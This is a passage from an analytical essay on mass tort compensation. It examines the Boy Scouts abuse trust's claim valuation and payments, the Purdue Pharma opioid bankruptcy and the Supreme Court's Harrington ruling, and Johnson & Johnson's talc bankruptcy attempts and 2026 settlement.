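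| Effect on mental health, relationships and schooling | 1.25 | $1,050,000 |
| Knew the abuser through church (−0.40); unprotected sponsor shares the blame (−0.33) | 0.27 | $283,500 |
| First payment | 1.5% | $4,252.50 |

A lawyer charging a 40 percent fee would take $1,701 of that payment and leave the man about $2,550. Even if the trust eventually paid 5 percent of his claim's value, which is above the rate LaGrone reported, he would receive a total of $14,175 before fees.

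Small choices in the method change the claim's value a great deal. The trust adds the two reductions together, so they remove 73 percent. If it applied them one after the other, they would remove about 60 percent and the claim would be worth $422,100. The man was 39 when the Boy Scouts filed for bankruptcy, which was under Oregon's age limit of 40 for suing. If he had been 41, the trust would probably have reduced the claim again for lateness.

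This precision looks excessive when the first payment is only 1.5 percent of a claim's value. Raising the multiplier for the effect on this man's life from 1.25 to the maximum of 1.5 would add $56,700 to his claim but only about $850 to his first payment. A claim must be worth more than $233,000 for its first payment to exceed the flat $3,500 paid to claimants who answered no questions. A man who proves a tier 4 claim at base value has received $2,250.

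Claimants who want a more individual judgment can ask a retired judge to estimate what a jury would award. In the top tier, the trust pays any part of an award above $13.5 million, five times the grid's maximum, only after it has paid other claims.

Large dollar values also raise claimants' hopes. Bloomberg Law interviewed a retired man in Florida, living on $1,700 a month, who learned in April 2025 that his claim was worth $668,000. His first payment would be about $10,000. The fund for victims at USA Gymnastics avoided this problem by giving each claimant points and setting the value of a point only once the total was known. But the Boy Scouts trust has a reason to use dollars. Under its rules, the full value of a claim counts as the Boy Scouts' legal liability however little the claimant receives, and Houser can bill the insurers for that amount, which she could not have done with points.

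### What the trust has paid

By November 4, 2025, the trust had paid $268 million to 29,710 people whose claims went through the grid, or about $9,000 each. In a sworn statement, Houser said that by August 10, 2025 the trust had approved 35,373 claims worth $20.6 billion, an average of about $580,000. Another 22,279 were waiting. Joy and colleagues project a total of more than $33 billion for grid claims alone, predict that claimants will eventually get 4 to 7 percent, and conclude that the trust is heading for insolvency.

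The arithmetic is correct, but "insolvency" is imprecise. A trust that pays a percentage of each claim does not have to run out of money, because the trustee can keep the percentage low. The stronger complaint is that claimants voted on a promise of full payment. About 85 percent of those who voted accepted the plan, and they made up 59 percent of all claimants. After the vote, at the court's trial on the plan, the Boy Scouts' experts testified that paying every valid claim in full would cost no more than $3.6 billion.

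That estimate was doubtful even at the time. The Manville planners had misjudged how many people would claim, but the Boy Scouts court already knew the number when it approved the plan, which included the grid. If all of the roughly 58,000 claims later submitted for scoring had been placed in tier 5 at base value, they would have totaled $4.35 billion. So the estimate could be right only if the trust rejected a great many claims or cut them heavily for lateness, and it has rejected very few.

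The trust's administrators told claimants in 2025 that the amount they receive "almost certainly will not" match the value of their claims. They say any large improvement depends on the insurers that have not settled, and Houser has told survivors at public meetings that she expects $4 billion to $4.4 billion from those insurers. Joy and colleagues answer that only 20 percent of such money would go to grid claimants, with the rest reserved for people who chose independent review. That limit makes a large difference to what the man in the booklet would receive. The figures below exclude running costs and reserves and are based on an assumed $33 billion in grid claims.

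| Money available | Share of grid claims | Total on a $283,500 claim |
|---|---|---|
| $2.46 billion fund only | 7.5% | $21,000 |
| Fund plus 20% of $4.2 billion | 10% | $28,000 |
| Fund plus all of the $4.2 billion | 20% | $57,000 |

Joy and colleagues blame the shortfall on the settlement with Hartford and Chubb, whose policies they describe as practically unlimited. They may be right that $1.5 billion was too little. But the policies were worth only what a court would make the insurers pay, and the insurers that refused to settle had paid nothing on bills of nearly $7 billion. Joy and colleagues also complain in their brief that the trust has undervalued the claims of most of the firm's clients, but raising those values would increase the shortfall.

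Running costs explain little of the shortfall. LaGrone's *Attorneys collect millions while Boy Scout sex abuse survivors wait for payments* (2026) put trustee and legal fees at nearly $40 million by late September 2026. The full cost is probably higher, since Bloomberg Law had reported administrators' fees of tens of millions of dollars a year. Still, $40 million spread over $33 billion in claims would add only about $340 to the payments on the Oregon claim.

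### Three years of appeals

The bankruptcy court confirmed the plan in September 2022. A group of 144 claimants, fewer than one in 500, appealed because they wanted to keep the right to sue local councils and sponsors. Some insurers appealed too. The plan took effect while the appeals continued, but the settling insurers' money stayed in escrow, and the trust could make only small payments.

In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled against forced third-party releases in the Purdue Pharma case. The ruling seemed to support the argument that claimants had made against the Boy Scouts plan, but the plan had already been running for more than a year. At the hearing that November, the Third Circuit judges suggested that undoing it would be impractical, as Knauth (2024) reported in *US court reluctant to blow up Boy Scouts’ $2.46 billion sex abuse*.

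In its May 2025 ruling, the court acknowledged that the plan would be unlawful if proposed now, according to *Boy Scouts Bankruptcy Plan, Abuse Deal Avoids High Court Review* (Wolf, 2026). However, under bankruptcy law, an appeal cannot undo a completed sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court has paused the sale. The insurers had bought back their policies in such a sale, and the releases were part of what they paid for. The court therefore dismissed the claimants' appeal. It also upheld the plan against the insurers' objections.

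This rule makes sense for ordinary sales, since few people would buy a bankrupt company's warehouse if they might have to return it three years later. Its effect was harsher here because the property included protection from other people's lawsuits. There was also a practical reason to keep the plan in place. Carrier Management (2026) reported the Boy Scouts' warning that, if the plan were overturned, they would have to demand money back from survivors who had just begun to receive it.

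Seventy-five former scouts from Guam asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and it refused on January 12, 2026. The Boy Scouts had told the Court that a refusal would release the escrow money immediately. Their lawyers then had to explain in a letter that the insurers insisted on waiting until the deadline for asking the Court to reconsider (Huston, Andolina and colleagues, 2026). The deadline passed on February 6, and the trust could then collect about $1.65 billion.

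The appeals had kept two-thirds of the fund unavailable for almost three years. More than 2,000 claimants had died by June 2025, most without receiving anything. Payments were also delayed because the trust still had nearly 20,000 claims to review that summer. In June 2026, after the case had ended, *Years Later, Boy Scouts Abuse Claimants Still Have Questions* (Lever, 2026) reported that the trust was getting more questions from claimants than ever.

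### Minors and people who did not remember

Some victims could not reasonably have met the bar date. The plan treats a person abused before the bankruptcy filing as a future claimant if, at the time of the filing, he was under 18 or was unaware of the abuse because of repressed memory. The second ground applies only where the state's highest court recognizes repressed memory, an idea that many psychologists dispute. A man who had always remembered the abuse but could not yet speak about it was not a future claimant. If he missed the bar date, he could still claim for a local council's share of the blame where state law allowed, but his claim would be worth much less and could be paid only from that council's contribution.

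The future claimants' representative cannot unreasonably withhold his consent to a change in the rules, and he has no say over the value of individual claims. He joined the Coalition in asking the Supreme Court to leave the plan in place, but their interests diverged once it was final. Krause and Kinsman's *Boy Scouts of America Litigation Update February 2026* (2026) reported to the firm's clients that Houser and the committee for present claimants had agreed on a second payment. The representative disagreed with Houser about how much to hold back for future claims, and the firm warned that the judge might have to decide.

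Future claims are a smaller problem here than in the asbestos trusts, because the plan covers only abuse before February 2020. But they can arrive for decades. A boy who was ten when the Boy Scouts filed for bankruptcy could bring a timely claim under Oregon's age limit until about 2050, while a third of current claimants are already 65 or older.

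## Purdue Pharma and the opioid trusts

Many people who became addicted to painkillers cannot say which company made their pills, unlike former scouts, who usually know which organization ran their troop. Purdue Pharma, owned by the Sackler family, began selling the opioid OxyContin in 1996 and filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in September 2019. Its bankruptcy plan took effect on May 1, 2026, and will pay out about $7.4 billion. Injured people will share up to $865 million of that, or about 12 percent. Most of the rest will go to state and local governments, which must spend it on treating and preventing addiction.

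### A harm with many causes

Reuters' *After waiting years for justice, many Purdue opioid victims are defeated* (2026) follows the case of Tammy Blanton, who died of an accidental overdose in 2017, at 58. Several providers had prescribed her opioids over decades, including more than 200 pills a month for two years. A medical examiner found that oxycodone, slow-release morphine, alcohol and anti-anxiety drugs contributed to her death. Purdue was the first to market both painkillers, but other companies later sold generic versions, and Blanton's daughter cannot prove who made the pills her mother took.

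Blame would be hard to divide even with perfect records. About 247,000 Americans died from overdoses of prescription opioids between 1999 and 2019, according to Law Week Colorado's summary of the Supreme Court's opinion in the case. Associated Press (2026) puts deaths from all opioids since 1999 at more than 900,000, with heroin and then fentanyl overtaking pills. If a man started on OxyContin after an injury, turned to heroin when his doctor stopped prescribing it, and died of fentanyl, Purdue's share of the responsibility for his death is a matter of judgment. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, even the justices overstated OxyContin's role in the epidemic.

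Purdue's misconduct was much easier to prove than its effect on any one person. An affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers, and Purdue itself pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2020.

The costs also spread well beyond patients and their families. When Purdue filed for bankruptcy, it faced about 2,600 lawsuits from individuals, businesses, states, cities and Native American tribes, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Modified Bench Ruling Granting Confirmation of the Eighteenth Amended Joint Chapter 11* (2025). An expert for the governments estimated Purdue's opioid liability at up to $8.8 trillion, more than a thousand times what its creditors will receive.

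### The money the owners took out

Purdue's revenue from 1996 to 2019 was about $34 billion, mostly from OxyContin, according to JURIST (2024). After the 2007 guilty plea, the Sacklers feared they would eventually be sued personally, and they began what the Supreme Court called a "milking program." According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's (2024) summary of the Court's account, the family took up to 70 percent of Purdue's revenue in a year, about $11 billion in all, and the company's assets fell by 75 percent. A 2019 audit put the total at $10.7 billion from 2008 to 2018, nearly half of which went to taxes the family paid on the company's behalf.

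A bankrupt company can sue to recover such payments under fraudulent transfer law. It has to show either that it made them to keep money away from its creditors, or that it got less than reasonable value for them while it could not cover its debts. Federal bankruptcy law covers payments made within two years before the bankruptcy filing. The company can also use state laws, which often cover four years or more.

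Purdue's creditors' committee drafted a 203-page complaint against the Sacklers. An expert for Purdue examined 37 transfers worth $1.4 billion and concluded that the family had not given reasonable value for them. The family's experts answered that Purdue had received reasonable value for $4.6 billion in tax payments and had been solvent in the years before a wave of lawsuits in 2017. They also said that one branch of the family kept its wealth mainly in trusts on the island of Jersey, where a court might not let creditors reach it.

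The solvency defense is a serious obstacle whenever harm takes years to surface, because a company can look healthy until the people it has injured start to sue. By then its owners may have taken out most of the money. Creditors can reply that Purdue should have counted the lawsuits it had reason to expect after 2007. But to win, they would have to show what those lawsuits were worth in, say, 2010, before most of them were filed.

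No court ever decided who was right. The Sacklers agreed to settle, and in return they wanted protection from everyone else's lawsuits.

### Harrington v. Purdue Pharma

Under the plan that the bankruptcy court approved in September 2021, the Sacklers would pay $4.325 billion (Purdue Pharma, 2021). In exchange, the plan released them from civil suits over Purdue's opioids, including suits by people who had never agreed to give up that right. Eight states, the District of Columbia and the U.S. trustee were among those who appealed, and a district judge threw out the plan that December. The family then raised its offer to between $5.5 billion and $6 billion, and the states dropped their objections. A federal appeals court reinstated the plan in 2023, but the U.S. trustee took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled 5 to 4 against the releases in June 2024.

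Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion rests mainly on section 1123(b) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lists what a plan may contain. Severson & Werson's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P. (2024) 144 S.Ct. 2071* explains that the list has five specific items, all concerning the bankrupt company's own rights and responsibilities, followed by a general permission for "any other appropriate provision." Gorsuch read that phrase in light of the five items and concluded that a plan can include other terms about the company's affairs but cannot cancel a victim's claim against somebody who is not bankrupt. Congress had allowed such cancellations only for asbestos, in section 524(g).

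Gorsuch also thought the Sacklers were asking for more than they could have gotten by filing for bankruptcy themselves. A person who files has to give up most of what she owns and still owes certain debts that arise from fraud. The law firm Katten quotes him as observing that the Sacklers had not put "virtually all of their assets on the table," although they wanted what amounted to a discharge.

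Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the four dissenters, relied on the breadth of the word "appropriate" and on the history of courts approving such releases in mass tort cases, according to *Supreme Court blocks OxyContin bankruptcy plan* (Howe, 2024). He also argued that without a release the Sacklers would not pay, and victims would be back in the race to the courthouse. Purdue had promised to cover its directors' legal costs and liabilities, so suits against the Sacklers could drain the company's funds too. He called the decision "devastating for more than 100,000 opioid victims and their families," as quoted in the American Health Law Association's summary.

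His warning proved wrong about the total, although individual victims did less well. The Sacklers offered $3 billion in 2019, raised their offer after each of the two court decisions against them, and by 2025 had agreed to pay $6.5 billion to $7 billion without any forced releases.

| | 2021 plan, as later amended | 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the Sacklers | $5.5–6 billion | $6.5–7 billion |
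| Fund for individuals | $700–750 million | Up to $865 million |
| Expected award, before legal fees | $3,500 to $48,000 | $8,000 to $16,000 |
| Sworn statements in place of records | Accepted | Not accepted |
| Who loses the right to sue the Sacklers | Everyone | Creditors who opt in |

The fund for individuals grew, but the largest award fell by two-thirds, and tens of thousands of people lost their chance of payment. It is unclear whether the ruling caused these changes. The ruling forced the parties to reopen the deal, but it did not concern the evidence a victim must provide. ProPublica, which investigated the new terms with The Philadelphia Inquirer, found no explanation for them in the court records.

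### The plan in force

The Sacklers will pay $6.5 billion over 15 years. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) lists payments of $1.5 billion at the start, $500 million after each of the first two years and $400 million after the third. Purdue adds about $900 million at the start. If the rest of the family's money arrives in equal yearly amounts and money earns 5 percent a year, the family's payments are worth about $5.1 billion today. The family's witnesses testified that it was giving up substantially all its assets, but one of them put those assets at about $8.6 billion. On these rough figures, the Sacklers could keep around $3.5 billion.

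The money passes through nine trusts. One collects most of it and distributes it to the others, and one winds up Purdue's remaining affairs. The other seven are for state and local governments, tribes, public schools, healthcare providers, health insurers, emergency room doctors and injured individuals.

More than 99 percent of the creditors who voted accepted the plan, and liquidating the company would have been much worse. Purdue's financial adviser estimated that liquidation would raise at most $3.4 billion, of which the Justice Department would take $2 billion under the 2020 plea agreement. Individuals, states and tribes got nothing in all but one of the scenarios he tested.

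The releases now bind only creditors who agree to them, and voting for the plan does not count as agreeing. Creditors who release the Sacklers get a share of two pools of money, one for Purdue's claims against the family members and one for creditors' own claims against them. Those who decline can still sue the family, but they get money only from the first pool and from Purdue's other assets.

The Supreme Court expressly left open what counts as consent, and bankruptcy judges have since disagreed. In 2024 a judge in Texas let Robertshaw, a maker of appliance parts, bind creditors who had failed to opt out. A judge in Delaware, in the case of the mushroom grower Smallhold, refused to bind creditors who had not voted. Only about 58,000 of Purdue's nearly 140,000 individual claimants voted, so treating silence as consent could have ended the claims of some 80,000 people who did not vote.

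Opting in is voluntary, though most individuals had little reason to refuse. According to Reuters, no individual has won an injury suit against Purdue or the Sacklers, and a person who expects $8,000 cannot pay for years of litigation against a family with billions. The family can also deduct some of its costs of fighting holdouts from what it owes under the settlement, so creditors who settled help pay for its defense. All eligible states joined, though they could afford to refuse.

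Purdue no longer exists. Its business passed to Knoa Pharma, which belongs to an independent nonprofit foundation. Knoa received $135 million in cash and nearly all of Purdue's other assets. It still sells opioids, but a court order bars it from marketing them, and an independent monitor checks that it complies. Its surplus goes to addiction programs and the development of treatments. The Manville Trust held shares in the reorganized Manville company and profited when their value rose. Purdue's injured claimants have no stake in Knoa, so their fund does not depend on how many opioids Knoa sells.

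On May 1, about $815 million went into the trust for individuals, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, an account by Purdue's lawyers at Davis Polk. As of early December 2026, the trust does not appear to have announced any payments.

### Who can prove a prescription

Purdue had encouraged people to file claims on a seven-page form that did not require detailed records. Under the 2021 plan, claimants without a prescription record could still qualify through an old mention of the drug in other records, such as police or rehabilitation files. According to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Victims Struggle With Purdue Pharma Settlement’s High Bar*, they could also submit two sworn statements, their own and one from someone with first-hand knowledge. The trust's administrator could reject any he found unconvincing.

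In the spring of 2025, the parties removed the sworn statements from the rules. ProPublica and the Inquirer read nearly 1,000 pages of hearing transcripts and found no in-depth public discussion of the change. Cindy Singer, whose son died of an overdose after taking OxyContin for a construction injury, voted for the plan and regrets it. She did not know that a sworn statement had ever been an option.

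Claimants then had until late July 2025 to send in their evidence, almost four years after the final deadline for filing claims. About 63,000 did. By late April 2026, Judge Sean Lane had dismissed more than 40 percent of all claims, mostly because the claimants had not responded.

Many of the missing records no longer existed. Florida requires doctors to keep records for only five years after they last see a patient, and people harmed in the early 2000s had no reason to save their pill bottles. One prisoner wrote to the court that his pharmacy had closed years earlier. Records that survive often name the drug but not its maker, which excludes many patients whose pharmacies may have supplied generics. People who never had a prescription of their own, such as teenagers who bought OxyContin on the street, are also excluded. The trust addressed a request for documents to a Massachusetts man three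 years after his death, and his widow learned that it would deny the claim because nobody had replied.

By contrast, Jill Cichowicz expects a payment for the death of her twin brother. He had kept careful notes on his medicines, and her family saved his bottles and hired an investigator. The rule therefore tends to favor organized families with money over people who lost their homes or went to prison because of their addiction.

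Lane called the requirement "an exceedingly low bar." It is low compared with a lawsuit, in which a claimant would also have to show that Purdue's pills caused her injury. The trust largely accepts a prescription in place of that proof, much as an asbestos trust relies on evidence that a worker handled the company's product. But the bar is higher than at some other trusts, since asbestos claimants can often use testimony from co-workers, and the Boy Scouts trust accepts a man's own sworn account.

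Edward Neiger, whose firm helped represent about 30,000 victims, told Reuters that the other side would not agree to pay anyone without a prescription, and that the choice was to accept this or wreck the settlement. He may be right about the negotiations, but the rule saves the Sacklers little or nothing, because the fund's size does not depend on how many people qualify. The rule moves money from claimants without records to claimants with them. If all 140,000 claimants had shared $865 million equally, each would have received about $6,200 before fees and costs. If only the 63,000 who sent in evidence shared it, the average would be about $13,700.

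A less drastic rule would have accepted sworn statements as proof and paid the old minimum of $3,500 to another 50,000 people. That would have cost $175 million, or about $2,800 for each of the 63,000. Some of the statements would have been false. The Boy Scouts case also shows that requiring little proof can spread a fund very thin, though a low flat payment limits that risk.

The 2025 plan simplified the awards as well. Their size now depends on how long doctors prescribed opioids to the victim, whereas the earlier rules provided more for addiction and death. The family of someone who died may receive as little as $8,000. Supporters argue that a simple scale costs less to run and gets money out faster. Lawyers may still take up to 40 percent, which would leave $4,800 of an $8,000 award.

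### Programs instead of payments

The strict rule matters more because individuals share such a small part of the money. Their share is even smaller across all opioid settlements since 2019, which are worth about $57.8 billion. Purdue's fund for victims is more than eight times the combined size of those from Endo and Mallinckrodt, two other bankrupt opioid makers, yet all three funds together make up less than 2 percent of that total.

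There is a good argument for putting most of the money into public programs. A county may be unable to show which company's pills harmed a particular resident, but it can count overdoses and add up its treatment spending. A clinic can help people with no prescription records, including those who started on street drugs. The need also continues. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Model Opioid Litigation Proceeds Act* (2026) cites federal estimates of nearly 44,000 opioid deaths in the year to November 2025.

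Payments would also be small if everyone who was harmed received one. Ignoring costs and delays, splitting $7.4 billion among the 140,000 people who filed claims would give each about $53,000, which could change a person's life. But millions of Americans became addicted to opioids. Split among three million people, the same money would give each less than $2,500.

Lane gave other reasons for approving the split. The states' lawsuits had driven Purdue into bankruptcy. Individuals were to receive their money "virtually immediately" after the plan took effect, while governments would wait up to 15 years and bear the risk that the Sacklers could not pay. He also cited testimony from Arkansas that programs funded by opioid money had saved lives. The argument about speed is now weaker, because individuals had apparently received nothing seven months after the plan took effect, although their money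 was at least in the trust.

In the plea agreement, the Justice Department also agreed to reduce its $2 billion claim by up to $1.775 billion for value that Purdue paid to state, local and tribal governments. This explains why governments had to receive a large amount, but not why they are getting far more than $1.775 billion.

Sean Higgins, a lawyer for victims, made the opposing case to Bloomberg Law. The states' claims, he said, "ride off the tragedy and suffering of my clients," yet the states get most of the money. Partnership to End Addiction's *Judge approves Purdue opioid settlement* reports that some objectors at the hearing on the 2025 plan wanted individuals to receive all of it. Others complained that a mother had to document her son's prescriptions while a state did not have to prove harm to any particular person. This objection is hard to answer, because if statistics can justify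 paying a government, they could also justify modest payments to people who cannot identify the maker of their pills.

In 1980 California's Supreme Court did something similar when it let women sue over DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, without proving which company made it. Each manufacturer could owe damages in proportion to its share of the market. Most courts have not extended that rule to other products, but a settlement can adopt terms that a court would not impose. Under such terms, Blanton's daughter would have received a reduced payment instead of none.

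The case for public programs also depends on whether governments add the money to what they already spend. Suppose a city spends $1 million a year on addiction treatment, receives $1 million from a settlement and then cuts its own contribution by the same amount. It has spent every settlement dollar on treatment, but no additional person gets treated. *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind over Washington, D.C.'s 2027 budget. Governments can legitimately use damages to reimburse taxpayers for costs they have already borne, but doing so fits poorly with a plan whose supporters justified the governments' share by the lives that the money would save.

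Pennsylvania expects more than $205 million from the Purdue plan. *Why PA moms boycotted an opioid money listening session* (Mahon, 2026) reports that some bereaved mothers stayed away from a public session held by the state's opioid trust because they considered the trust's oversight flawed. Programs can also take years to begin. Oklahoma settled with Purdue separately in 2019 and used the money to create a foundation for addiction research. *Construction begins on new labs in Tulsa for foundation created by Oklahoma* (Pfeifer, 2026) reports that the foundation started work on its headquarters in October 2026, seven years after the settlement.

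## The talc and Roundup cases: companies that could still pay

Johnson & Johnson and Bayer each faced tens of thousands of cancer lawsuits, Johnson & Johnson over its talcum powder and Bayer over its weedkiller Roundup. Unlike Purdue, both companies could still pay their debts. A solvent company can defend each case and pay when it loses. But new suits keep coming as long as people fall ill, and a single jury can award more than a billion dollars. Both companies therefore wanted to settle all claims, present and future, at once.

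Johnson & Johnson first tried to resolve the talc claims through the bankruptcy of a subsidiary it had created to hold them. After courts rejected this, it offered a settlement that each claimant could join or decline. For the Roundup claims, Bayer used a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position and the outcome binds anyone who does not opt out in time.

| | Talc bankruptcy plan (2025) | Talc settlement (2026) | Roundup class settlement (2026) |
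|---|---|---|---|
| Total | About $9 billion | $5.5 billion or more | Up to $7.25 billion |
| Payment period | More than a decade | 18 months | Up to 21 years |
| Who is bound | Everyone, if 75% of voters accept | Only those who join | Everyone exposed who did not opt out |
| Future claimants | Included | Left out | Included if diagnosed in the next 16 years |
| Status in early December 2026 | Rejected | Conditional on 95% participation | Approved, open to appeal |

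### A subsidiary made to hold the claims

Women who had used Johnson & Johnson's baby powder said its talc contained traces of asbestos and had given them ovarian cancer or mesothelioma. The company denies this. Its record at trial was mixed, according to Insurance Journal's *J&J Can Contest Evidence Linking Its Talc to Cancer, US Judge Rules* (2024). In one case, 22 women with ovarian cancer won a $2.1 billion judgment. In another, a New Jersey appeals court threw out a $223.7 million verdict because it found the plaintiffs' expert testimony unsound.

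In October 2021 Johnson & Johnson tried a maneuver known as the Texas two-step. Texas law allows a company to split in two and choose which half gets which assets and debts. When its consumer business split, one half kept the products and staff, and the other, LTL Management, received the talc claims. LTL filed for Chapter 11 two days later. The filing stopped the suits against LTL, and the bankruptcy court extended that protection to Johnson & Johnson, which had not filed and so did not have to run its business under court supervision.

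The obvious objection to the split was that it cheated claimants by separating them from the money. To answer it, Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company promised to cover LTL's talc costs up to the value of the consumer business, about $61.5 billion. In January 2023 the Third Circuit ruled that a company must be in real financial distress to file for Chapter 11 in good faith, and it looked at the finances of LTL itself. Because of the promise, LTL could draw on more than ten times the roughly $4.5 billion that talc had cost the business up to then, so the court ordered the bankruptcy dismissed.

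Under this test, a company does not have to be insolvent, but it must be close to serious financial trouble. Manville was also solvent when it filed for bankruptcy, but its lenders were about to gain the right to demand early repayment.

LTL filed again within hours of the dismissal in April 2023, with less money behind it. The new offer was worth $8.9 billion (Fortune 2023). A judge dismissed that case too, because LTL was still not in immediate distress. The rule gives a parent a reason to fund its subsidiary less, because generous funding weakens the subsidiary's case for bankruptcy. But a parent that provides too little risks a suit for fraudulent transfer, like the one Purdue's creditors drafted against the Sacklers.

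The company made its third attempt in Texas, outside the Third Circuit's territory, and collected votes before filing. In 2024 it proposed to pay $6.475 billion over 25 years for all current and future ovarian cancer claims if 75 percent of claimants agreed, according to RTTNews. A notice from the subsidiary, then called LLT Management (2024), put the offer at about $8 billion, the undiscounted sum of the payments. By the time the court ruled, the company had raised its offer to about $9 billion and the subsidiary had become Red River Talc.

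Johnson & Johnson told investors that 85 percent of claimants supported the plan, according to Quartr's *Johnson & Johnson (JNJ) Investor Update summary* (2026). Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan in March 2025. He found that lawyers had cast thousands of votes without proper authority from their clients, and that the plan released other companies without claimants' real consent. A 75 percent threshold protects claimants only if they authorized the votes cast for them. Johnson & Johnson did not appeal and returned to fighting the lawsuits, according to ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight* (2026).

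The two-step has worked better in North Carolina, where the federal appeals court makes it much harder to dismiss a bankruptcy for lack of good faith. Georgia-Pacific, which makes paper and building products, used a similar split to put its asbestos claims into a subsidiary called Bestwall. Bestwall filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017 and was still in bankruptcy eight years later.

### Should a solvent company be allowed in?

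Anthony Casey and Joshua Macey, law professors who defend mass tort bankruptcy, write in a 2024 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that their colleagues have largely greeted it with "skepticism and alarm." Defenders argue first that ordinary courts cope badly with so many claims. The federal courts had sent the talc suits from across the country to a single court in New Jersey, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. After a decade, that court had six cases ready for trial. At a hundred trials a year, trying all 69,000 of its cases would take almost 700 years.

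Jury trials also treat similar people very differently. The 22 women who won $2.1 billion received an average of about $95 million. At the average payment in the 2026 settlement, the same money would have paid roughly 29,000 women. A lawsuit also sets nothing aside for people who are not yet ill, whereas a bankruptcy court can appoint someone to represent them and require the plan to reserve money for them.

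The race to the courthouse harms slower claimants only when the money might run out, which weakens this argument. If the company can pay everyone, a large verdict for one woman doesn't reduce what the next can recover. Large verdicts may still be arbitrary, but that is a problem with juries and appeals rather than a reason for bankruptcy.

The two-step also changes who bears the loss. In an ordinary Chapter 11 case, the owners generally keep nothing unless creditors receive full payment or agree to take less. In a two-step, shareholders keep the whole business while claimants lose access to juries and punitive damages. Critics had long objected to one of the world's most profitable companies using rules meant for bankrupt ones, according to Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026). The bankruptcies also delayed the federal talc suits for more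 than three years, and hundreds of the women suing died before their cases were resolved. A defender could fairly reply that if a plan had been approved in 2022, many of them would have been paid sooner.

The best argument for this route is that it protects future claimants, but how much that matters depends on the company. A woman who falls ill in 2045 will probably still be able to sue Johnson & Johnson. Few other companies are as likely to exist and be able to pay in twenty years.

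### The 2026 talc settlement

In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson agreed to settle about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims for an estimated $5.5 billion. The agreement came five days after a judge cast doubt on nearly all of the claims.

A woman suing over talc has to show that it can cause ovarian cancer and that it contributed to her own. The second, which lawyers call specific causation, is much harder to show because ovarian cancer has several other risk factors and often no known cause. In May 2026, two cancer specialists testified about the six cases chosen for trial. Knapp (2026), in *Judge questions evidence behind 69,000 Johnson & Johnson talc lawsuits*, reports that one knew of no way to rule individual risk factors in or out, and that the other had considered the known risk factors but could not exclude unknown causes. Reed Smith, a law firm whose post on the ruling is openly sympathetic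 to defendants, says the two doctors accepted this as an "immutable limitation of scientific knowledge."

A simple example shows why this is so damaging. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 women get a certain cancer, and 130 of every 10,000 women who used a certain powder get it. The powder causes 30 of those 130 cancers, but nobody can tell which 30. For any one of the 130 women, the chance that the powder was responsible is 30 in 130, or 23 percent:

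chance that the product caused the illness = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk = (1.3 − 1) ÷ 1.3 ≈ 23%

Courts normally require a plaintiff to show that her account is more likely true than not. On these figures alone all 130 women would lose, including the 30 whom the powder really harmed. The chance passes 50 percent only if the product more than doubles the risk. (The formula assumes that the powder adds cases and does not merely bring forward cancers that would have appeared later.)

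The plaintiffs withdrew both experts in June and then tried to bring them back. On July 22 Judge Rukhsanah Singh, who wrote of her "deep skepticism," ordered the roughly 69,000 women in the federal litigation to show why the court should not dismiss their cases. Their lawyers argued that a woman only has to show that talc was a major contributing factor, and that testimony about six women should not decide the cases of tens of thousands of others. The women's answers are due November 19, according to Verus' *J&J Talc MDL Judge Orders Thousands of Plaintiffs to Defend Their Claims*.

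Five days after the order, Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced the settlement and called the litigation meritless. It still had good reasons to pay. The order had not dismissed a single case and did not bind state courts, and a California jury had awarded $966 million to the family of one baby powder user the previous October. Claims Journal quotes an analyst, Holly Froum, who thought a dismissal unlikely and expected settlement costs of $10 billion to $12 billion if the number of suits reached 93,000. The company had set aside $11 billion. A settlement at half that figure looks like a discount for weak evidence. A court could not have given the women that kind of partial payment, because it has to award either full damages or nothing.

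The average comes to about $72,000 a claim before legal fees. The $5.5 billion total is an estimate. Chris Seeger, a lawyer who helped negotiate the settlement, told Reuters that it sets specific values for qualifying claims and has no cap, so the total could reach $7 billion or more, as Carrier Management reported. In a mass tort trust, unexpected claims reduce everyone's payment, but here Johnson & Johnson bears the cost, which only a company with plenty of money can credibly promise to do.

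The deal takes effect only if claimants with at least 95 percent of the claims join, which leaves room for about 3,800 holdouts. Each woman can in theory refuse and keep her lawsuit, but the condition puts pressure on her through her lawyer. A firm with 2,000 clients cannot collect its fees on any of them until enough claimants across all firms have signed. Merck's 2007 settlement over the painkiller Vioxx went further, requiring participating lawyers to recommend it to all their eligible clients and, where ethics rules allowed, to stop representing those who declined. As of early December 2026, Johnson & Johnson does not appear to have announced whether the talc deal has reached 95 percent.

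Women who have not yet sued get nothing from it. Seeger said that excluding them left more money for current plaintiffs than the bankruptcy plan had, and allowed payment within 18 months instead of over more than a decade. A woman diagnosed in 2030 can still sue, but she will need the same evidence that the two specialists could not supply. She will also have far less bargaining power than a woman suing alongside 76,000 others.

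### Amchem and Ortiz

Companies can include future claimants in a class-action settlement without going through bankruptcy. Asbestos companies tried this twice in the 1990s, and the Supreme Court rejected both settlements.

In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), 20 companies had negotiated a settlement covering everyone exposed to their asbestos who had not yet sued, possibly millions of people. The lawyers filed the lawsuit and the settlement on the same day and never intended to try the case. The Supreme Court held that the class members had too little in common, because they had handled different products for different lengths of time, and some were dying while others were well. Their interests also conflicted. The sick wanted large payments at once and the healthy wanted a fund that would keep up with inflation, but the same representatives had acted for both. The Court also doubted,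 without deciding the point, that any notice could be adequate for people who did not know they had been exposed or could not foresee how ill they might become.

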